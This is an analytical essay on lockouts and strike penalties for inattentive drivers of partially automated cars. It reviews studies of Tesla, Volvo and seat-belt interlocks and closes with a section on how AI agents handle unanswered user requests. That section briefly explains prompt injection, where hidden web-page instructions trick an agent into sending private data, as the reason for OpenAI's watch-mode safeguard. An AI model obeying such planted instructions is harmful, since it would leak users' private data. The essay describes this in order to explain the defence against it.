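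A week's suspension leaves time for an appeal. To make one, the driver needs to know what the car recorded, including when each warning began, which sensor triggered it and when they responded. Regulation No. 157 already requires conditionally automated cars to store data showing how the driver and the system interacted, and a strike system could use a similar record. The manufacturer should also let the driver keep using the automation while it examines a plausible complaint about a faulty camera, unless the record shows that the driver was asleep.

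Regulation No 171 requires manufacturers to explain to drivers, free of charge, how the system detects disengagement and how it handles privacy. The required topics don't include lockouts or how to contest them. Regulators could easily add both. A lockout can deter only drivers who know about it, and a driver who is wrongly locked out, for example because of sunglasses, needs to know whom to ask to restore the function.

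## Testing whether supervisors pay more attention

A manufacturer can easily count lockouts, but the count doesn't show whether lockouts make drivers watch the road better. A test has to measure separately whether drivers answer the car's warnings, look at the road, understand what is happening there, and crash less.

A driver can achieve one of these without the others. Someone reading a message can silence a warning by nudging the wheel with a knee, and someone who looks up may still need several seconds to notice that the traffic ahead has stopped. Responses to warnings are the easiest to measure, because the car records them, but they are the weakest evidence of safety. Crashes matter most, but they are so rare that there may not be any in a study of a few dozen drivers. Extra effort is not enough either, since the recruiters who spent longer on each application in Dell'Acqua's experiment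 did not make clearly better decisions.

### Fourteen drivers and a month of Autopilot

In *Finding windows of opportunity*, Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024) from the IIHS and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) watched 14 people learn to use Tesla's Autopilot. After an hour and a half of training, each driver used a 2020 Model 3 as their own car for a month. None had used partial automation before, and 12 of the 14 were men.

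At the time, Autopilot measured attention only by whether the driver applied a turning force to the steering wheel. If the sensor detected none for a while, the car showed a silent message and a flashing blue light. If the driver still did nothing, it usually added one tone and then two. Finally, it sounded a continuous tone, slowed down and locked the driver out of the automated steering for the rest of the drive. The researchers' cameras filmed the driver, the display and the road. Analysts labelled the driver's hands, glances and other activities frame by frame, from ten seconds before each warning to ten seconds after it.

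The drivers covered 12,161 miles with Autopilot on and received 3,858 warnings. All but 72 ended at the silent message. Of the 72 that escalated, 16 ended in a lockout. One driver had 12 of the lockouts, three others had the remaining four, and ten had none.

| | Week 1 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Silent reminders per 1,000 miles | 262 | 331 |
| Average length of a silent reminder | 3.45 seconds | 3.08 seconds |
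| Escalated warnings per 1,000 miles | 4.2 | 1.5 |
| Lockouts | 9 | 1 |
| Driver had a hand on the wheel when the warning began | 80% | 43% |

Silent reminders became 26% more frequent over the month, while escalations became 64% less frequent. Drivers also became less engaged in the seconds around the silent reminders. Between week one and week four, the share of time with no hands on the wheel rose by 33 percentage points, and the share spent on activities unrelated to driving, such as using a phone or eating, rose by 9 points.

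### Why the fall in escalations was misleading

Drivers had also learned how long they could ignore the car before its warnings escalated. They let it remind them more often, responded while the reminder was still silent, and went back to what they were doing. Those who let go of the wheel after a warning did so about a second sooner in week four than in week one. A manufacturer that tracked only escalations would have missed this and concluded that drivers were paying much more attention.

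Multiplying the frequency of the warnings by their average length gives a total of about 16 minutes per 1,000 miles in week one and 17 minutes in week four. Drivers' lapses had become shorter but more frequent.

Counting silent reminders would have been misleading too, because the sensor detected force rather than hands. About half of the silent reminders went to drivers who already had a hand on the wheel. This was most common in week one, when many drivers were probably still learning how hard to pull. If the warnings that analysts could label were typical, warnings to drivers with no hands on the wheel rose from about 50 to about 190 per 1,000 miles, a much larger increase than 26%.

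The evidence about where drivers looked is less clear. In week four, they spent nine percentage points more time around silent reminders looking away from both the road and the display, but eight points less looking at the display. These changes nearly cancel out, so the time they spent looking at the road probably changed little.

The reminder also drew drivers' eyes away from the road. They looked at the road 77% of the time just before a silent reminder but only 56% of the time during it, mostly because they looked at the central display, where the message appears. A driver who responds to a reminder may therefore be paying less attention to the road for a few seconds.

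Mueller and colleagues did not measure attention over whole trips, so the rise in disengagement is harder to interpret. Once drivers had learned to satisfy the sensor with a hand on the wheel, they would have triggered the remaining warnings mostly when they were busy with something else. Their behaviour around the warnings would then have looked worse even if they were no less attentive overall.

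The effect on safety is also uncertain. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) notes that the risk of a crash grows with the length of a lapse, which suggests that short lapses are safer. But they can become so frequent that the attention between them is of little use.

### Whether the lockouts deterred anyone

Lockouts fell from nine in the first week to four, two and finally one. Mueller and colleagues conclude that slowing the car and locking the driver out effectively deter serious misuse, both at the time and in the longer term.

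The decline is consistent with deterrence, but it could have other causes. Every driver faced the same lockout, so there was no comparison group to show how quickly drivers would have improved just by getting used to the car. One driver also accounted for most of the lockouts, so a change in that driver's commute could have produced much of the trend.

Drivers may also have learned to satisfy the sensor without watching the road any more than before. Analysts could see the driver's hands in nine of the 16 lockouts, and in eight of those the driver was already touching the wheel when the first warning appeared. Some of these drivers may have ignored the warnings, while others may not have realised that they had to turn the wheel slightly. Either group could have avoided the next lockout with a small tug. Analysts could tell where the driver was looking in only five of the lockouts, too few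 to settle the question.

Three of the four drivers who were locked out tried to switch Autopilot back on during the same drive, in two cases two seconds after losing it. Without the lockout, they could have turned it back on almost immediately. This is good evidence that a lockout stops people who have just misused the automation from using it, but not that they drive more attentively next time.

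### Distraction in the Volvo study

A companion study, *Rinse and repeat* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024), measured distraction during all motorway driving above 25 mph, not just around warnings. The researchers lent each of 29 people a 2017 Volvo S90 with Pilot Assist, a partial automation system, for four weeks. Volvo updated the software twice during the study, so the researchers divided the drivers into three groups. The first update made the automated steering available more continuously, and the second made the hands-on warnings escalate in colour and sound.

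The table shows how much of the time drivers were using a phone, operating the car's controls, eating, grooming or doing something similar.

| Group | No automation, weeks 1–2 | No automation, weeks 3–4 | Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before either update | 12.1% | 16.8% | 5.7% | 18.8% |
| After the steering update | 12.8% | 9.6% | 7.4% | 24.7% |
| After both updates | 15.2% | 18.7% | 31.8% | 33.7% |

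The drivers with the strongest warnings were the most distracted, but the warnings may not have caused this. The researchers had recruited this group for its higher motorway mileage, and its training emphasised the benefits of the automation. Reagan told the IIHS that the team couldn't say for sure whether the software changes explained the differences.

The large increases in the other two groups are based on very little driving. In the second half of the month, the group that drove before either update used Pilot Assist for only about an hour in total, and the group that drove after the steering update used it for about 36 minutes, so one long distraction, such as a meal, could noticeably change either group's figure. The group that drove after both updates used it for 7.9 hours in the same period, so its figure is more reliable. It shows that drivers can be distracted a lot even with escalating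 warnings, but not how distracted the same drivers would have been without them.

### What drivers say about lockouts

Surveys can reach many more people who have experienced a lockout. *Habits, attitudes, and expectations of regular users of partial driving automation systems* (Mueller, Cicchino and Calvanelli, 2024) reports a 2021 survey of 604 American drivers who regularly used General Motors' Super Cruise, Nissan's ProPILOT Assist or Tesla's Autopilot. Only Super Cruise and Autopilot had lockouts.

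Among Super Cruise users, 44% said the system had at some point switched off while they were driving and could not be turned back on, as did 39% of Autopilot users. These are probably overestimates, because at least 20 people described something else, such as the system switching off in bad weather or when they steered. Many respondents blamed their own distraction or said they had taken their hands off the wheel. But nine Autopilot users said the car had failed to detect their hands on the wheel, which would mean the lockouts penalized them by mistake.

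In both groups, 54% of those who reported a lockout were at least somewhat annoyed by it. Only about a fifth of those who had received attention reminders were as annoyed by them. A lockout is therefore a real penalty for many drivers, but K in the readiness calculation would be small for the nearly half who were not even somewhat annoyed. A lockout for the rest of one drive might do little to change their behaviour.

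The survey asked whether attention reminders had changed drivers' habits, but only asked drivers who had been doing something else when a reminder came. Among Autopilot users, 36% said they now did those things less often, and 19% said more often. Among Super Cruise users, 7% said less and 10% said more. People may misremember or flatter themselves, so these answers are weaker evidence than video. The survey also ended in November 2021, when Tesla had barely begun to count strikes, so it provides little evidence about penalties that last beyond one drive.

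### Crashes after Tesla's recall

Crash reports come closest to measuring safety itself. Before Tesla's recall of December 2023, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) had examined 956 crashes reported up to August of that year. It set aside 489, for example because another vehicle was at fault or the data were insufficient. In 211 of the remaining 467, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or hit less hard.

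The recall, which extended suspensions to Autosteer, was meant to prevent such misuse. In April 2024, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether it had worked. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) lists 20 crashes and cites concerns raised by crashes in updated cars and by the agency's own preliminary tests. It also notes that part of the remedy required owners to opt in, and that drivers could easily reverse it.

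In one test with the cabin camera covered, NHTSA could not find any difference in when the warnings began between cars with and without the update, according to PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024). A driver who covered the camera might therefore have gained nothing from the recall, but the result doesn't show how the update performed when the camera had a clear view of the driver.

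The 20 crashes show that the recall didn't eliminate the problem, but not whether it reduced it, because NHTSA gives no mileage from which to calculate a crash rate. Even a reliable rate wouldn't isolate the effect of suspensions, since Tesla changed several controls at once and released further updates outside the recall. There are also few unrepaired cars left for comparison. By January 2026, Tesla had updated 2,007,492 of the 2,031,220 recalled vehicles, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026).

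NHTSA does not appear to have published a conclusion to this inquiry. Associated Press' *Tesla faces wider probe of self-driving feature* (2026) reports that a separate investigation moved to a more serious stage in March 2026. It covers nine crashes in which Tesla's self-driving software failed to alert drivers quickly in fog and other poor conditions. That investigation is about whether the car requests help in time, not whether drivers respond to the request.

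### A trial that would isolate the lockout

Mueller and colleagues wrote in their Autopilot study that it "remains to be seen" whether and how drivers change after a lockout in the real world. A randomised trial could test this.

The trial would recruit owners who already use the same partial automation system, so that they have finished learning how it works. For the first four weeks, every car would give the same warnings and make the same safe stop, without any lockout. Researchers would then randomly choose half of the drivers to face a lockout lasting one hour of driving after each driver unavailability response. The others would keep only the warnings and the stop, plus the compulsory lockout after a second response in countries that apply Regulation No 171. After 12 weeks, the researchers would remove the additional lockout and check over another four weeks whether any improvement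 lasted.

The comparison group is essential because drivers' habits change even without the lockout. AAA Foundation's *A multi method approach to understanding drivers experiences and behavior* found that drivers did more secondary tasks as they grew familiar with the research vehicles, whether or not they were using the automation. Without a comparison group, that increase could hide a real benefit of the lockout.

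The main measure would be the share of motorway driving time that drivers spend looking away from the road for more than two seconds at a time. Researchers should measure this with their own camera, and the analysts should not know which group a driver is in. The measure should cover all motorway driving, with and without automation. Otherwise, the lockout could appear to improve attention just by removing the least attentive drivers from the automated hours. To test whether the lockout also deters inattention, researchers could compare the two groups' behaviour before anyone has been locked out, and again after locked-out drivers regain access.

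Researchers would also record how quickly drivers respond to warnings, how often the car locks out an attentive driver, and how many drivers stop using the automation. To test understanding, they could put each driver in a simulator at the end of the trial, blank the screen without warning, and ask where the nearby vehicles were and what was about to happen. The simulator could also present a hazard that the automation fails to detect, which would be too dangerous to stage on a public road.

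The number of drivers needed in each group is roughly

n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)²σ²/δ²

where σ is the standard deviation between drivers and δ is the average difference the trial should be able to detect. The constants give the trial an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size at the usual 5% significance level.

Suppose σ is 12 percentage points, and the lockout reduces long glances by ten points, but only among drivers who would otherwise be locked out. If they make up four in 14 drivers, as in the Autopilot study, the average difference between groups is only 2.9 points, and each group needs about 277 drivers. Researchers can reduce this number by adjusting for how attentive each driver was in the first four weeks. If drivers' behaviour before and after assignment has a correlation of 0.7, each group needs about 142. If one driver in ten drops out, the trial needs to recruit about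 320 people in total. σ, the effect and the correlation are assumptions, so the researchers should check σ during the first four weeks and recruit more drivers if necessary.

Even 320 drivers would be far too few to measure the effect on crashes. If drivers crashed once per million miles and the lockout prevented a fifth of those crashes, detecting the difference would take about 350 million miles of driving in each group. At the Autopilot study's average of about 870 miles per driver per month, each group would need about 135,000 drivers for three months.

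Only a manufacturer could run a trial that large, but it would not need to install cameras or recruit anyone at a test site. Tesla delivered its recall by software update, and a manufacturer introducing a new lockout could use the same method to send it to a random half of its cars a few months before the rest. The regulator could then compare crashes and mileage in the two halves.

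## How penalties backfire

People can avoid a penalty without paying attention. Drivers can fool the sensor, switch the automation off or suddenly grab the wheel. Voters can get the penalty banned, and a manufacturer that loses customers over it can quietly weaken it.

### Drivers who defeat the monitoring

Suppose that staying attentive is as burdensome to a driver as losing two minutes per hour, as in the readiness calculation, and that the effort and worry of defeating the monitoring are equivalent to losing one minute per hour. A larger penalty for ignored requests will never make this driver attentive, because evasion is always less burdensome. The car has to make evasion itself more burdensome. If it caught the driver once every 20 hours on average, a penalty of more than 20 minutes each time would make attention the better choice.

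On 9 September 2026, Democratic congressman Raja Krishnamoorthi wrote to the US transportation secretary, who oversees NHTSA. *Krishnamoorthi Demands NHTSA Action After Tesla Drivers Caught Sleeping Behind the Wheel* (Office of Congressman Raja Krishnamoorthi, 2026) summarises the letter. It cites an NBC News investigation that found 43 videos of people apparently asleep in the driver's seat of moving Teslas, 17 of them posted in 2026. Some drivers told NBC they had evaded the cabin camera. Krishnamoorthi asked whether NHTSA had tested the monitoring with the camera's view impaired, and what findings would justify a recall.

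Popa (2026) reports in *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep* that NBC also found 13 citations issued to drivers in California. One owner who sleeps while the car drives told NBC that "as it's gotten better, the taboo has fallen away". In November, police in Ottawa stopped another sleeping Tesla driver, who was fined C$490, according to SlashGear's *'Full Self-Driving' Tesla Owners Can't Stop Falling Asleep At The Wheel*.

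The videos show that drivers can sleep in a moving Tesla, but not how often they do. People post unusual clips, and some may be staged. A short clip also can't show whether the driver had defeated the monitoring or whether the car was about to sound a warning. Similarly, KQED's *After Sleeping Tesla Driver Crashes Into Patrol Car, CHP Investigates* reports that investigators said the driver who hit a patrol car in Fairfield in October was not inebriated, but it doesn't report whether the car had warned him.

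Evasion is worse than ordinary neglect because it also disables the fallback. If a driver tricks the car into registering that someone is watching, the car will not sound a warning or stop. A penalty that pushes a driver from neglect to evasion therefore leaves everyone less safe than no penalty would.

Warning counts alone won't reveal the problem, because a driver who successfully evades monitoring gets as few warnings as one who is always attentive. A better sign of evasion is a sudden drop from several warnings per trip to none, with no change in the driver's mileage. Across a fleet, a manufacturer should be suspicious if warnings fall but crashes that an attentive driver could have avoided do not.

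The most direct remedy is to withhold the automation whenever the car's camera can't see the driver. The IIHS test protocol checks whether a system will start when its camera is covered or the driver's face is hidden, and whether it issues an alert within ten seconds if the view is lost while it is running. A second sensor makes evasion harder because the driver has to defeat both at once.

### The seat-belt interlock of 1974

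From the 1974 model year, American regulators required new cars without automatic protection such as airbags to have an ignition interlock, which kept the engine from starting until the people in the front seats had buckled up.

Leon Robertson of the IIHS observed drivers on the road for *Safety belt use in automobiles with starter-interlock and buzzer-light reminder systems* (1975). About 59% of drivers in cars with the interlock wore belts, compared with about 28% in 1973 models, which had only a light and a buzzer. The rest of the drivers in interlock cars had bypassed the system or unbuckled after starting the engine.

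The interlock also burdened people who had done nothing wrong. A bag of shopping or a dog on the passenger seat could stop the car from starting. Even a driver who always wore a belt on the road had to fasten it to move the car a few metres up the drive.

Congress ended the requirement in October 1974, little more than a year after the first of these cars went on sale. The same law barred NHTSA from requiring a warning buzzer that lasted longer than eight seconds, a limit Congress did not lift until 2012. The backlash against a harsh measure therefore kept the regulator from requiring a milder one for 38 years. Belt use was still low in the early 1980s, when surveys in American cities found that only 11% to 14% of drivers wore belts. Those surveys covered cars of all ages, so they don't measure the effect of the repeal.

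Early signs of a backlash include complaints from people who already comply and requests to dealers to disconnect the device. The best protection is a penalty that careful people almost never incur. A lockout after several ignored warnings comes much closer to this than the interlock did, if the sensors are accurate.

### Milder interlocks and part-time belt users

Later researchers tried devices that delay or restrict the driver but still let the engine start. Van Houten and colleagues (2010) fitted the vehicles of 101 commercial drivers in the United States and Canada with a device that kept drivers from shifting into gear for up to about eight seconds unless they buckled up. Belt use rose from 48% to 67% among the Americans and from 54% to 74% among the Canadians. The delay was short but came on every unbelted trip, so the result fits the finding from speeding tickets that frequent penalties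 can work even when they are small.

Kidd, Singer and colleagues tested a stricter device in *The effect of a gearshift interlock on seat belt use* (2018). They recruited people who had recently received a seat-belt citation and admitted that they didn't always buckle up. Compared with an ordinary reminder, an interlock that blocked the gearshift made them 21% more likely to wear a belt during a trip. But six of the 16 who drove with the interlock got around it, some by waiting for it to switch off. People who always wore belts accepted the device fairly well.

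A chime may increase seat belt use as much as an interlock does. In *The effects of persistent audible seat belt reminders and a speed-limiting interlock* (2019), Kidd and Singer lent cars to 49 people who wore seat belts only part of the time. Compared with a brief, intermittent reminder, belt use rose 30% with a 90-second chime, 34% with a chime that continued until the driver buckled up, and 33% with an interlock that held the car to a low speed. The groups were too small to rule out a real difference between the devices, and each driver had the car with the longer chime or interlock for only a week, which is too short for a backlash to build. Still, if a chime provides most of the benefit, a designer has little reason to risk the anger that an interlock can provoke.

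A chime that gets drivers to fasten their seat belts may do less to keep them attentive, because buckling up takes one action while watching the road takes continuous effort. Some Autopilot drivers learned to respond at the first silent reminder and then look away again, so the prompt produced the required action without lasting attention.

### Manufacturers that profit from fewer lockouts

A manufacturer that sells automation by subscription loses money when a penalty drives customers away. Tesla stopped selling Full Self-Driving for a one-time fee of $8,000 after 14 February 2026 and now offers only subscriptions, according to Bloomberg's *Tesla Driving System FSD Moving to Subscription-Only Model* (2026). A subscription cost $99 a month when the change was announced. Suspended subscribers can cancel and stop paying, while Tesla keeps the $8,000 from anyone who bought the system outright.

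If one in ten suspended subscribers cancels and would otherwise have paid for another year, each suspension costs Tesla an average of about $119 in lost revenue. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, also has a personal stake, because his pay depends partly on reaching 10 million active subscriptions. Tesla had 1.1 million at the end of 2025, according to InsideEVs' *Tesla Says It Has 1.1 Million Full Self-Driving Subscribers, Amid Controveries*.

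Tesla has relaxed its monitoring several times. In 2025, it cut the time a strike takes to clear from seven days to 3.5, according to Teslarati's *Tesla makes big change to Full Self-Driving doghouse that drivers will like*. As the earlier example showed, this mainly helps inattentive drivers. In December 2025, a user asked Musk whether drivers could text while the system was on. He answered, "Depending on context of surrounding traffic, yes," according to Fortune (2025), which noted that safety experts consider this illegal.

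In May 2026, Tesla released version 14.3.3 of its Full Self-Driving software. The Miami Herald's *Tesla FSD Now Nags Less, And That Has Safety Critics Worried* reported that this version gave drivers fewer alerts when they looked away and that Musk presented the change as an improvement. Teslarati's *Tesla scales back driver monitoring with latest Full Self-Driving release* reported that Musk confirmed Tesla had designed the version to prompt drivers significantly less.

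Customers read something different in the release notes. The June notes, copied in Tessie's *Version 2026.14.6.7* (2026), list "improved driver monitoring system sensitivity", with better handling of eyewear and variable light, and don't mention fewer prompts. The May notes, in Tessie's *Version 2026.14.6.6*, listed the same change as still to come, but Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v14.3.3 driver monitoring* reports that, according to Tesla, the change was already active in May. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether prompts fell because the camera made fewer mistakes or because Tesla let drivers look away for longer.

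Teslarati's informal tests suggest that Tesla allowed more inattention, at least in some settings. In the "Standard" driving profile, a tester scrolled on a phone for about 80 seconds without a warning. In the faster "Hurry" profile, a tester using the central screen got the first warning after about 31 seconds, and the most aggressive profile was even stricter. These were a few drives by one publication, and the driver may have glanced at the road at times. Regulation No 171 would require a warning after five seconds of looking away.

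Tesla has a reasonable argument for reducing some prompts. Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla eases driver monitoring system in latest FSD update* reports that drivers used to get warnings and even strikes for briefly using the touchscreen, such as to change a song. Removing those warnings could make the remaining ones more credible. Musk has also promised to reduce prompts in proportion to safety improvements, but more reliable automation makes drivers less attentive, so a better safety record doesn't by itself show that they need fewer reminders.

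Tesla's 2025 software showed drowsy drivers the message "Drowsiness detected. Stay focused with FSD." Topka, who directs defect investigations at NHTSA, wrote to Tesla that year with concerns that the function encouraged drivers to use the system when they might be unable to supervise it. She also asked whether it was related to public statements that an update would "reduce the need for driver attention". A drowsy driver may be safer using the automation for the few minutes it takes to reach a lay-by, but in that case the message should be to stop and rest. Electrek's *Congressman presses DOT on Tesla FSD after 43 sleeping-driver videos* argues that such a message shows the monitoring is designed to keep the feature on rather than to keep the driver awake.

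If warnings and strikes fall after a software update but an independent camera finds that drivers look away just as much, the manufacturer likely loosened the system under commercial pressure. If the update had only removed false alarms, genuine lapses would still trigger warnings as quickly as before. To check this, a regulator needs the manufacturer to report any change to the thresholds and supply glance data from before and after the change.

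A regulator can also set a minimum that the manufacturer can't relax. The Dutch vehicle authority approved Full Self-Driving (Supervised) under Regulation No 171 in April 2026, and five other European Union countries accepted its certificate, according to Popa. Tesla can't loosen the regulation's deadlines for warnings in those countries to sell more subscriptions. But the assessment behind the approval has been confidential since Tesla asked for secrecy in 2024, so outside researchers can't check how well the monitoring performed.

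### Penalties for people who did nothing wrong

Eye-tracking cameras make more mistakes with some faces than with others. In 2022, the Chinese car reviewer Chang Yan complained that the carmaker Xpeng's monitoring system mistook his small eyes for closed ones and deducted points from his assisted-driving score. Drooping eyelids, low sun and reflections on glasses can cause similar errors.

A low average error rate can hide false penalties that fall unfairly on a small group of drivers. Suppose a camera wrongly records a lapse on one trip in 200 for most drivers, but on one trip in ten for the 2% whose eyes it reads badly. The overall error rate is only about one trip in 145, but that 2% of drivers receive 29% of the false penalties. Someone in this group who makes two trips a day is wrongly penalized every five days on average, however attentive they are.

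Manufacturers should therefore look at how false penalties are distributed among drivers. If a small group of drivers gets frequent strikes but steers normally and rarely reacts late to traffic, the sensor is probably misreading them. The same is probably true of a driver whose strikes occur mostly at sunset or stop after a change of glasses.

Better cameras help, and the improvements in handling eyewear and lighting listed in Tesla's release notes address the right problem if they work as described. Manufacturers can also test the monitoring on a wide range of faces before they tie penalties to it. When the camera's reading is uncertain, the car can prompt the driver to put a hand on the wheel before it records a lapse. This takes an attentive driver a second or two, and if a sleeping driver doesn't respond, the car can still stop.

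Medical emergencies need different treatment, because the sensors may have correctly detected that the driver is unresponsive. A driver who faints at the wheel should not be able to restart the automation and carry on, so a lockout for the rest of the trip is a sensible precaution. But a strike that lasts into the following weeks serves no purpose. The manufacturer could wait a few days before applying any strike that follows a completed stop, and cancel it if an ambulance attended or the driver supplies other evidence of a medical emergency. It could avoid collecting details of the illness by asking only whether the driver needed medical help.

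### Grabbing the wheel to beat the deadline

If a penalty begins exactly ten seconds after a request to take over, the pressure to hurry is strongest in the final second. A driver who grabs the wheel at that point avoids the whole penalty, even if they haven't yet understood the traffic, but one who looks around for two more seconds receives the full penalty.

Simulator experiments show that drivers can put their hands back on the wheel before they are ready to drive well. Zeeb, Buchner and Schrauf (2016), in *Is take-over time all that matters?*, asked 79 people to take over from an automated car. Some had been writing an email, reading the news or watching a video. These tasks did not affect how quickly people returned their hands to the wheel, but those who had been reading or watching a video then drifted about eight or nine centimetres further from the centre of the lane than those with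 no task. The drift was harmless because the situations were not critical, but the result suggests that reaching for the wheel is almost a reflex and understanding the road takes longer.

Less time also makes takeovers worse. In *"Take over!" How long does it take to get the driver back into the loop?* (Gold et al., 2013), drivers in a simulator had either five or seven seconds to take over before reaching an obstacle. Those with five seconds decided and reacted faster but generally drove worse.

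Both experiments used tasks and deadlines instead of penalties. No published experiment appears to have tested whether the threat of a strike makes people take over too soon. Researchers could test this in the same simulators by telling half of the participants that a late response will cost them part of their payment. If the penalty causes hurried takeovers, that group should touch the wheel sooner but look at the mirrors less, brake harder and wander more within the lane.

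On the road, many takeovers in the last second before the deadline would be a warning sign, especially if drivers then steer or brake sharply. A manufacturer that measures only response times would mistake these takeovers for successes.

The simplest remedy is to stop the countdown to the penalty as soon as the driver clearly begins to respond. A driver who puts down a book and looks at the road after six seconds has complied with the request. The car can keep driving while they take in the traffic, or begin a gentle stop if there is too little road left to wait. Either way, the driver should not receive a strike for needing a few more seconds. To prevent abuse, the car can resume the countdown if the driver looks away again.

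### Avoiding the fallback itself

Using a safety net can damage a bank's reputation. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, has a discount window that lends to sound banks that are short of cash. If other banks find out that a bank has borrowed there, they may think it is in trouble. During the financial crisis, the Federal Reserve also began to auction loans against the same kinds of collateral. Many banks bid at once and received the money a few days later, so taking part was a weaker sign of desperation.

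*Discount window stigma during the 2007–2008 financial crisis* (Armantier, Ghysels and colleagues, 2015) found that banks bid more for the auctioned loans than the discount window would have charged them. They were willing to pay about 0.44 percentage points extra to avoid the window, and 1.26 points after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed. On a 28-day loan of $1 billion, those premiums are about $340,000 and $980,000.

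The Federal Reserve had set a price for using the discount window, but banks worried more about what others might think if they used it. Penalties that rely on exposure are hard to calibrate for the same reason. A designer can set a lockout to last one hour but has no control over how harshly an employer will judge a report that the driver was asleep.

Drivers can avoid the fallback by switching off the automation. In 2025, Musk acknowledged that the monitoring was too sensitive and often led users to disengage Full Self-Driving for minor tasks, according to Drive Tesla Canada. A driver who switches it off to change the navigation loses automated steering just as they look down. A drowsy driver with four strikes has a similar incentive to turn the system off and drive manually, in a car that won't stop if they fall asleep.

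The car should therefore keep monitoring for drowsiness during manual driving, so that drivers still get warnings when the automation is off. It should also let drivers ask for a safe stop at any time without receiving a strike, because someone who asks to stop when they feel faint is using the fallback properly.

Manufacturers can tell whether drivers are avoiding the penalty by looking at what they do in the minutes after a warning. If drivers often turn the automation off, look down and turn it back on, the penalty is probably shifting their distraction to manual driving.

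### Penalising drivers for steering

Some cars unintentionally penalize drivers for paying attention. A driver who nudges the wheel to give a cyclist more room is doing what partial automation requires. If this switches off the lane centering, the driver has to turn it back on and may decide it is easier to leave the wheel alone. The IIHS objects to this design because it risks discouraging drivers from staying physically engaged. Its protocol calls for systems that let the driver share the steering.

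The nuisance is small but frequent. If a driver makes ten small corrections an hour and spends six seconds restoring the system each time, engagement takes up a minute per hour. That is half the two-minute burden of staying ready in the readiness calculation. A penalty would have to be correspondingly larger to compensate, so removing the nuisance is easier.

Tesla's June 2026 release notes describe another possible example. The car displays the distance travelled since the driver last intervened, and an app shows the longest streak. This rewards drivers for not intervening, although their job as supervisors is to intervene when the car makes a mistake. Drivers who care about the number have a reason to hesitate even then. There is no public evidence that the counter has caused a late intervention. Manufacturers can look for the effect by comparing how often drivers make small corrections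 before and after such a feature appears, on the same roads and with the same software.

A car with shared steering adds the driver's effort to its own and keeps helping when they relax their grip. It still needs to detect when the driver wants full control, for example from a firm turn of the wheel or a press of the brake. If the threshold for handing over control is too low, every correction turns the system off, and if it is too high, the driver has to steer against the system in an emergency.

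## Whether AI agents should make unanswered requests inconvenient

Users of AI agents face much the same choice as drivers. A user might tell a coding agent to build an online shop, then go to lunch and find an hour later that the agent had stopped after five minutes to ask a question. The agent's developer could let it carry on without an answer, but the user would then have less reason to answer next time.

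Agents send two main kinds of request. They ask permission to do something, such as delete a file, or they ask a clarifying question to get information they lack. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) gives the example of an agent building a checkout that needs to know whether customers can combine a coupon with a loyalty discount. An agent can leave an action undone if nobody answers its permission request, but if nobody answers the question about discounts, the agent has to guess or leave part of the checkout unfinished.

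### What an agent can do when nobody answers

When a request goes unanswered, the agent can continue with a default answer. In mid-2026, Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, did this after 60 seconds without a reply. A developer complained in the blog post *Make Claude Code wait for your answer again* that this can be too little time to decide. Anthropic then turned the countdown off by default, although users can still switch it on. With the countdown on, the agent proceeds with whichever option is selected when the time runs out, according to Classmethod's *I investigated the automatic continuation setting (askUserQuestionTimeout)*. That option may be hard to undo, so a developer who wants a reversible default has to choose one deliberately.

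Jules, Google's coding agent, writes a plan before it writes code. If the user leaves the page, the plan is approved automatically when a timer runs out, so there is "no need to babysit", according to Google's *Reviewing plans & giving feedback*.

Alternatively, the agent can pause only the work that depends on the answer. *AutoSwarm* (2026) describes a design for groups of cooperating agents in which only the action that needs a reply waits, while unrelated work continues.

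An agent can also pause all its work while it waits for an answer. Software built on Claude does this by default for both kinds of request, because Anthropic's tools halt the agent until the software returns a response. The pause matters little for an agent with one small task, but an agent in charge of many tasks could lose a lot of time.

Another option is to pass the request to someone else, as a ship's bridge alarm does. In AutoSwarm, a question left unanswered too long goes to a supervising agent, which can seek clarification or reassign the work. An engineer quoted in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* built a prototype that sent sensitive requests to a workplace chat for a person to review. A colleague may be able to judge whether a command is safe but not know the shop's discount policy.

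Finally, the agent could start its next session with fewer permissions, much as a driver loses the automation after too many strikes. Claude Code does something similar for a different reason. In its auto mode, an automated check, rather than the user, reviews each action. If the check blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Withdrawing permissions after silence would mean the agent has to ask more often when its user is already not answering.

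### OpenAI's watch mode

OpenAI's watch mode made it inconvenient for users to stop watching ChatGPT agent, which could browse websites and act on them for the user. The mode applied only on certain sites and paused the work when the user became inactive, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI unveils ChatGPT agent that gives ChatGPT its own computer*. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas* describes a similar safeguard in the Atlas browser for sensitive sites, such as those of financial institutions.

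A user who wandered off while the agent was on a bank's website would come back to an unfinished task. This was mainly meant to protect against prompt injection, an attack in which instructions hidden in a web page can trick an agent into sending private data to a stranger. A tricked agent may not ask for permission first, so a user who is watching could catch an attack that a user waiting for a request would miss. But a user could presumably stay active without reading the screen, as a locomotive engineer can reset the alerter without looking at the track.

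Both products have since been withdrawn or replaced. ChatGPT agent "is no longer available", according to OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT agent*, which still describes watch mode. OpenAI scheduled Atlas to stop working on 9 August 2026, according to *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work*.

For browser tasks, OpenAI now directs people to cloud browser, which runs on a remote computer and keeps working after users close their own computers. It pauses when it needs information, a sign-in or a confirmation, and is designed to ask before making a payment or doing anything else that's hard to reverse. OpenAI's help page, *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, doesn't mention watch mode.

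In this product, OpenAI asks the user to respond when called instead of watching throughout. The difference resembles that between conditional and partial automation in cars. OpenAI replaced the whole product, not just the safeguard, so the change doesn't show that watch mode failed.

### The argument for a deliberate cost

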